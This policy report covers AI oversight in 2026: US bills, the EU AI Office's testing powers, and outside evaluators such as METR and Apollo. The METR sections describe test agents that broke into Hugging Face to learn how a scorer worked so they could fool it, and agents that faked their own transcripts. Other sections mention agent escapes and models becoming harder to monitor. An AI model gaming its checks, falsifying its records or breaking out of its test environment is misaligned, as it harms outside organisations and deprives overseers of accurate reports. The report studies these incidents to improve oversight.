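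Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, said in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because their behavior becomes harder to explain. An auditor hired under the accord would face the same difficulty and would have only as much access as the company allowed.

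### Bills in Congress

Several bills would replace promises with duties. None of them had become law in early December 2026.

| Bill | Who would test | What the government could do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | ban release by developers that refuse to take part | proposed in 2025 by senators Hawley and Blumenthal |
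| FRONTIER Act | private verification organisations | block dangerous models | introduced in July, since revised by one of its two main authors |
| MONITOR Act | private verification organisations | require approval before release | newly proposed by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside companies | set safety standards and block release | discussion draft from both parties |
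| AI Kill Switch Act | no testing scheme | order a slowdown or shutdown | in a House committee |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would most directly provide the access that the institutes lack. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that released a covered model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. However, the bill makes release depend on taking part in the tests, not on passing them. If the Energy Department discovered a serious danger, it would still need another power to keep the model off the market. The computing threshold could also become outdated as developers learn to build stronger models with less computing, and changing it would require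 a vote in Congress.

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme partly to find out what permanent rules should look like. The department would recommend a plan to Congress within 360 days and update it every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is a sensible way to legislate while the science is new, because evidence from compulsory tests would inform the later rules. Daniel Ho of Stanford University warned that the government needs reports of what goes wrong after release as well as tests before it, but the bill has no standing system for such reports.

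The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. As introduced, it set duties for developers based on their size, including independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also have barred states from imposing new duties in these areas. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since revised it to keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Obernolte, its sponsor, had not signed on to the changes by the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the bill may have lost its Republican support.

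*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR and SAFE AI acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The paper judges the SAFE AI Act the strongest because government staff would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The act would also let the American centre limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities and require people to oversee AI research. The centre would then be a regulator and no longer test by agreement, so it would face the conflict between helping developers and judging them that the British committee wants to avoid.

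Hashim and colleagues also wrote that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If that is right, officials already have an informal say over releases, even though the centre has no legal power to block a release and the accord does not give it that power. Informal approval would combine some of the worst features of both systems, because developers could not appeal against decisions and the public could not see the reasons for them.

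The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Lawmakers introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill's definitions would apparently have excluded it. The October guidance on control incidents was written for such cases, but it is voluntary.

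Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Senator Maria Cantwell, one of their leaders on technology, published her own principles in October, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

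## A regulator with power to test: the European AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator with the kind of powers that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand information about the most advanced AI models and test them itself. The Commission can then fine a developer or take its model off the European market. As far as the public knew in early December, the Commission had only demanded information.

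### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

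A developer can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

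In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue that this approach is too narrow. A small model built into critical infrastructure could do widespread damage without coming near the threshold, while a large model that few institutions rely on would exceed it. They also object that the Act ties risk to the capabilities of single models, whereas research on financial crises examines how failures spread between institutions. Many AI agents acting at once could fail together in a similar way.

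These are good reasons to regulate more than frontier models, but they are weaker reasons not to use the threshold to decide who must test. A developer can estimate its computing needs before training starts, when there are no capabilities to measure yet. The Commission can also update the threshold without a new law, while changing the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require new legislation.

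### From the developer's own tests to a recall

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains. If the Commission is not satisfied, it can use four main powers.

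| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | demand documents and information | to check compliance, or at the reasoned request of the Act's scientific panel |
| 92 | evaluate the model, itself or through appointed experts | when the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | request safeguards, or that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | when necessary and appropriate; a request for safeguards needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
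| 101 | fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | intentional or negligent breach, including refusal of a request |

Under Article 92, the AI Office can run an evaluation to check whether a developer has followed the rules, but only if it first finds the information obtained under Article 91 insufficient. It can also run one to investigate a systemic risk, and doesn't need that finding to do so. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk.

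The upper limit on fines in Article 101 rises above €15 million once a company's turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

None of these articles makes a developer pass a test before it releases a model. In urgent cases, however, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to issue interim orders before it opens formal proceedings, including an order that keeps a model off the market. These orders require a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. If a model proves dangerous even though its developer followed the rules, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

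### How the Commission would test a model

The same regulation lets the Commission request as much access as the developer's own employees have. This can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the computers that run the model. Evaluators may also be able to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. The developer must not impose limits that would materially hamper the evaluation. British and American institutes have to negotiate for this kind of access.

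The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model on them. But logs help people notice when an agent leaves its test environment, so evaluators need good monitoring of their own when the developer's logs are off.

The Commission can use outside experts for the testing instead of its own staff. It can invite experts to apply, keep a standing list of them, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement. The Commission has said that a call for tenders on AI safety included a contract for evaluating agents. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise.

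Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer. It must also look at contracts between the expert and developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This is sensible because only a few dozen organisations do this work and many have tested for developers, so automatic disqualification could exclude the people who know the models best. A developer can object to an expert's appointment, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

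### When a developer must use outside testers

The requirement for outside testing comes from the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, not from Article 55 itself. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. One covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, under the conditions described earlier. The other applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

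An exception of this kind is hard to avoid while so few organisations can do the work, but a developer could trigger it by offering too little money or time. When a developer relies on the exception, the AI Office should ask what terms the developer offered.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer has to give them enough access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas SecureBio had four to test GPT-6 Astra. After release, developers must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model meets the same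 "similarly safe" test. Small and mid-sized companies must also follow these rules, but they can ask the AI Office for support or resources.

The developer still chooses and pays its evaluators, much as sellers of securities choose their rating agency. The Code guards against the resulting conflict of interest less strictly than the rules for the Commission's own experts, whose recent contracts the Commission must examine. A company that has not signed the Code can also try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

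### The scientific panel

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. *Article 68* requires its members to be independent of every AI developer. The Commission has also named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

Under Article 90 the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model that is below the computing threshold, or lead the AI Office to evaluate a model. The panel can therefore correct for some of the threshold's weaknesses, if its members notice the dangerous model. If the panel needs more information, it can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer.

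An alert from the panel does not oblige the Commission to act. If the Commission had to answer each alert with published reasons, leaving out anything dangerous, outsiders could see whether officials were taking the panel seriously. The Commission should also avoid appointing the experts who raised an alert to run the evaluation that follows, since they would have a reason to prove themselves right.

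### What has happened since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

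The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer into thinking a reply was optional. A company may decline to answer a "simple" request from the AI Office about certain AI systems, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to supply the information.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could recall the models (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel to discuss the incidents. The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about them (Punto Informatico's *Commissione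 europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

A second round of questions followed in November. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

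In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Even if proceedings opened in December, they would begin about five months after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI released Astra in the meantime.

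Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

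A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a middle position, saying the Commission would not apply the rules while a model was being tested but would if the model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission could then punish an escape, but it could not inspect weak containment beforehand, when the evidence would be more useful for preventing accidents. The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission grounds for a broader interpretation, but the courts may have to decide.

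### A proposal for better evaluation standards

If the Commission relies on a test to restrict a model, it will have to defend the quality of that test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper written mostly at the research organisation RAND, proposed that a group of independent researchers set and update standards for such tests. The standards would have four aims.

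| Aim | What it means | Example of a problem | Possible standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | the result is true within the test | rewording the questions changes the score | enough tasks and runs, and checks for contamination |
| External validity | the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Meta tested whether Llama 3 refused harmful requests, but users can cheaply remove its safeguards | strong elicitation and advice from experts on the risk |
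| Reproducibility | the same test gives consistent results | the report leaves out the settings | secure sharing of data, code and settings |
| Portability | other organisations can run the test | the test works only on the developer's software | shared software that works with any model |

Portability is especially useful in Europe because the developer, the AI Office and appointed experts may all evaluate the same model. If the AI Office cannot run a developer's test on its own computers, it has to build a new one or trust the developer's result. But a portable test can still be flawed, and if everyone uses it, their agreement is only weak evidence that the result is right.

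Paskov and colleagues also wanted the taskforce to approve evaluators and review them about once a year. It would audit evaluations by developers, outside testers and the AI Office itself. They suggested placing the taskforce within the scientific panel or the Advisory Forum, a body that advises the Commission and the AI Board. The panel would keep it independent of industry, while the Forum would give it access to companies' knowledge and to standards organisations.

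Existing bodies have taken on part of this work. The Code calls for developers' evaluations to be internally and externally valid and reproducible. Article 68 tasks the panel with helping to develop evaluation methods. According to Uuk, the Forum considered work on AI companions and agents at its second meeting in November, but the published account does not mention evaluation standards.

The largest gap is in oversight of the testers. The Commission vets the experts it appoints, but developers decide whether the evaluators they hire are qualified, and no separate body routinely audits the AI Office's tests. The Code also calls for valid tests without specifying how many runs are enough or how to score a model that cheats. A taskforce could answer these questions and update the answers as models change.

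Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that a taskforce could do harm. Extra procedures might discourage new evaluators from entering a field that already has too few, and official standards could give people a false sense of security. They also warn that slow hiring and lower salaries than industry pays could make it hard to recruit experts. A sensible start would be to audit a small sample of important evaluations and publish the faults, before requiring every tester to obtain approval.

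### Too few staff to test many models

The AI Office had 140 staff before enforcement began, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts whom Stein and colleagues consulted thought that red-teaming one high-risk model could take 10 to 100 people for a month. If the 40 safety staff did nothing else, they could test four models at once at the lower figure, but would be too few to test one at the higher figure.

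The Commission can reply that it does not need to test every model, because developers must do the routine work. The AI Office can save its own tests for cases where a developer's answers look incomplete or the danger is serious, and outside contractors and the panel add to its capacity. This division of work is reasonable, but the staff still need enough expertise to recognise a misleading report and check a contractor's results, as the 737 MAX case showed.

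### Trust in developers' own results

In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training. They also asked the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market.

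The Act gives developers reasons to be honest. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office, and employees can use its whistleblower tool. But a penalty deters only if someone is likely to discover the breach. With a 10% chance of discovery, a fine of 3% of turnover has an expected cost of 0.3% of turnover, which a company might accept to avoid delaying an important release. Occasional evaluations without a prior complaint would raise the chance of discovery. Article 92 allows some of these when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk.

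### One office as author and judge

The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code, and the Commission then accepted it as adequate. The same institution now decides whether developers comply. If a developer follows the Code and its model still causes serious harm, the Commission will have a reason to blame the developer instead of admitting that the Code was too weak. It can also choose the test, appoint the testers and set the fine.

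Combining these jobs has advantages. Paskov and colleagues assume that standards carry more weight when the institution behind them can enforce them. Officials who see how developers respond to a rule are also well placed to improve it. Outside experts led the drafting of the Code, and the member states' board also accepted it. The Act still applies if the Code falls short.

Developers also have procedural rights. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see more. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. These rights protect a company against an unfair penalty, but they do not help the public if the Commission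 is too lenient. An independent audit of the AI Office's evaluations, as Paskov and colleagues proposed, would help with both problems.

The Commission could well be lenient because it also negotiates trade for the EU, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the tension. Nothing in Bloomberg's report shows that this has delayed the case, but the Commission has not published a timetable that would let outsiders tell a diplomatic delay from a careful investigation.

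## Private evaluators inside AI companies: METR and its peers

The European AI Office can demand access to a model, but private evaluators have to negotiate for it. Most are non-profits with a speciality. METR measures time horizons and studies whether models act against their developers' wishes. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Transluce is a non-profit AI research group, and Irregular is a company that mainly tests models' hacking abilities.

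A contract sets what the evaluator can see, how long it has and what it may publish. The developer usually has more bargaining power, because an evaluator that turns down poor terms cannot test the unreleased model anywhere else. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

METR tried a different timetable in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and to those models' unedited written reasoning, for an assessment that covered one month. An assessment of a fixed period can cover models that a company uses only internally, and its deadline does not depend on a launch date.

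### What evaluators can see

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

| Level | What the evaluator can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
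| Black-box | the model's answers and basic documents | basic checks and some weaknesses |
| Grey-box | also some internal data, unedited reasoning, and the ability to train the model further | a better measure of the most the model can do |
| White-box | also the model's weights, its training data and the developer's internal findings | probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

Black-box testers learn only how a model answers the questions they think to ask, and they can easily mistake the cause of an answer. For example, a model that gives a useless reply about a virus may lack the knowledge or be withholding it. An evaluator with grey-box access can train the model to stop refusing, then repeat the question. If the answer is still useless, a lack of knowledge becomes the more likely explanation.

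The three levels mostly describe access to the model. An evaluator may also need staff interviews and records of what the model did inside the company, which a developer can grant or refuse separately from model access. An evaluator with the weights but no records could study what the model might do without knowing how it had behaved inside the company.

### The security risks of deeper access

Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each type of access could contribute to eight security risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, not that an attack is likely. The averages in the table, which do not come from the paper, count low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and leave out risks the paper treats as not applicable.

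| What the evaluator can do | Risks rated high | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model's internals | tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the test | 2.6 |
| Use the model's tools and outside connections | access that outlasts the test | 2.5 (two risks rated) |
| Read the model's internals | theft of the model, accidental exposure | 2.3 |
| See training data | copying the developer's methods, accidental exposure | 2.2 |
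| Use the computers that run the model | stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test | 2.0 |
| Put questions to the model | bypassing safeguards | 1.9 |
| See evaluation data and results | accidental exposure | 1.8 |
| See the model's settings | none | 1.8 |

The access that gives an evaluator the best evidence is also useful to a thief or saboteur. Retraining a model can reveal hidden abilities, but it can also remove the model's safeguards. Anyone who can read the weights may be able to copy them, and a developer cannot take back a leaked model. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

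Even black-box access carries some risk, because a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers. Hurel and colleagues therefore want protections at every level of access. Evaluators could work in secure environments that block data exports, with credentials that expire automatically. The developer could check an evaluator's security before granting access.

Some of these protections weaken the test. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries, which could reveal the test questions. EU rules let the Commission require a developer to turn off logging of the evaluator's queries, but a private evaluator would have to negotiate this in its contract. As a compromise, a third party could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

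The ratings are indicative. Hurel and colleagues consider only harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and mostly set aside misbehaviour by the model itself, which turned out to be the main problem in the summer of 2026.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The next day it agreed terms with OpenAI, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

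The agreement listed seven questions. Six closely resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The two sides agreed to leave out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI was responding properly.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, though they had planned to stay for two. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board.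 The two sets overlapped, so METR had about 1,300 different transcripts in total.

METR significantly revised its report after each return visit. If it had stopped after two days, it would have relied on less than a quarter of these transcripts, all of them chosen by the company under investigation. To check the final set for gaps, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript behind each one. It estimated that the set contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

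#### What METR concluded about motive

Each agent had to retrieve a flag by exploiting a specified software flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited as intended. Many agents therefore had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. A natural assumption is that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they believed that the system would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on that check, and the flags alone would have earned a pass.

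Better protection of the answers would have prevented little, because the agents already had them. Accurate records matter more, since some agents experimented with faking theirs. METR found successful fakes in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

METR needed the transcripts to establish any of this. Black-box tests might have shown that the models were willing to cheat, but not what they believed about the scorer.

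#### What METR could not check

According to The Decoder, METR had set out what outsiders would need for a thorough investigation. It received only part of this at OpenAI.

| What METR wanted | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| complete transcripts | most of the relevant activity, with small parts missing |
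| staff interviews | nine researchers |
| searches of the training data | outside the agreed scope |
| experiments that remove parts of the training data | outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated the internal model after the incident and restricted its own researchers' access too. METR could therefore review what the model had done but could not test whether it would do the same again. The investigation also covered events only up to 13 July, although OpenAI has said agents compromised more of its systems after that date.

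Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. When reading the transcripts, it missed data, invented differences between datasets, and often accepted an agent's own account of its behaviour uncritically. METR found no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have noticed them. Some analysis by a rival company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had agreed to share the data.

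METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except an outline of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. A statement like this is an easy way to show readers whether confidentiality has changed a report.

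METR also admitted that it wanted to keep good relations with AI companies and avoid discouraging them from inviting investigators in. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stood by its conclusions. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but METR had not seen them in advance and did not verify them. The investigation provides good evidence about what the agents did and why, but little evidence about whether OpenAI managed the danger well.

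### The promise of embedded evaluators

METR had to reconstruct the attack afterwards. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with continuing access to staff, systems and records, might notice a problem while it is happening. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models in training, follow release decisions and talk to employees. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports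 that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

| Developer | Evaluator | Position by early December 2026 | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | partnership announced | test models, their alignment and their safeguards |
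| Anthropic | METR | access began by mid-October | assess risks |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | at work as an evaluator | not set out in the announcement |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | signed, with six people for four months | check whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | signed, with one of two assessments only preliminarily agreed | look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring |
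| OpenAI | Transluce | signed | find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | signed | study models' internals during training |

None of these evaluators appears to have published a report from its embedded work by early December. METR has promised to publish its findings on Anthropic. Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI. Its four months will end in mid-March 2027 if they began when it signed.

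*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each evaluator what it needs for an agreed task, and METR can set its own priorities only within one training run. This access may be enough to answer a well-defined question, but an evaluator with an employee's freedom could also find a problem that nobody had thought to put in the contract.

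Goodfire is closer to a contractor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A company that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

#### Apollo's four claims

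Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models:

- training did not reward them for undermining their developer's control;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- they have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use may only mean that nobody caught it misbehaving. Apollo should therefore measure how often the monitoring catches a known attempt before giving much weight to the lack of alarms.

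Under the agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo has independent evidence for it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from a mistaken or careless remark, but an employee's warning about a problem that left no written trace may never reach the public.

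### The October dismissals

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

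OpenAI disputed this account. It said that it remained committed to embedded assessors, that working with independent safety organisations was a core part of its safety work, and that it was finalising contracts. It signed the four agreements the following month.

Both accounts could be partly true, since sharing information with an evaluator could break a company's confidentiality rules. Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to settle the matter. But if employees believe talking to evaluators could get them fired, they will say less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Contracts could reduce this fear by listing what employees may discuss, forbidding retaliation for discussing it, and letting evaluators interview staff without a manager present.

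### What independence consists of

METR does not take payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access.

#### Payment

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. OpenAI also compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, and says payment never depends on the result, according to the marketing company Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Such a rule prevents the crudest form of bias, but an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

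Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A damaging evaluation could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as its evaluation contract. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address this conflict.

#### Repeat access

An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access. The non-profit news site CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. METR's admission about its Hugging Face report shows how this pressure can work even when an evaluator is open about it. A developer doesn't have to threaten the evaluator, because the evaluator knows that the developer decides whether to invite it back.

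#### Editorial control

When the evidence includes security details, it is hard to avoid giving the developer some power to redact, but the developer could use that power to hide embarrassing facts by calling them confidential. METR handled a similar problem well when it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covered automated AI research. It published both its original review and a version that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how Anthropic's response had affected METR's judgement (METR, 2026).

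#### Staff movement and personal ties

METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs possible bias against the need for skills rather than banning every tie.

Koivula and Tlaie point out that the prospect of a future job can also influence an evaluator. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed would help, but a long one could discourage people from becoming evaluators.

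#### Equity

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer loses money if an unfavourable report lowers the share price. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Koivula and Tlaie add that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time, so an organisation that hires them may take on the conflict too. The organisation could keep those employees off evaluations of their former company until they have sold their shares.

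Ties to investors are harder to judge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, questioned METR's independence because it has ties to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR says that neither AI companies nor the executives who run them give it money, which addresses the charge of direct payment but not the concern about investors. A full list of METR's large donors and their stakes in AI companies would let readers judge those ties.

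#### What the open letter demanded

In September, AI researchers and evaluators published a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. More than 100 people had signed it by the 18th, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the total later passed 200. The reports in The Straits Times and Jefferson Public Radio list these demands:

- AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, or have other significant commercial business with them;
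- payment should not depend on the findings;
- evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest;
- companies should admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as their own safety staff.

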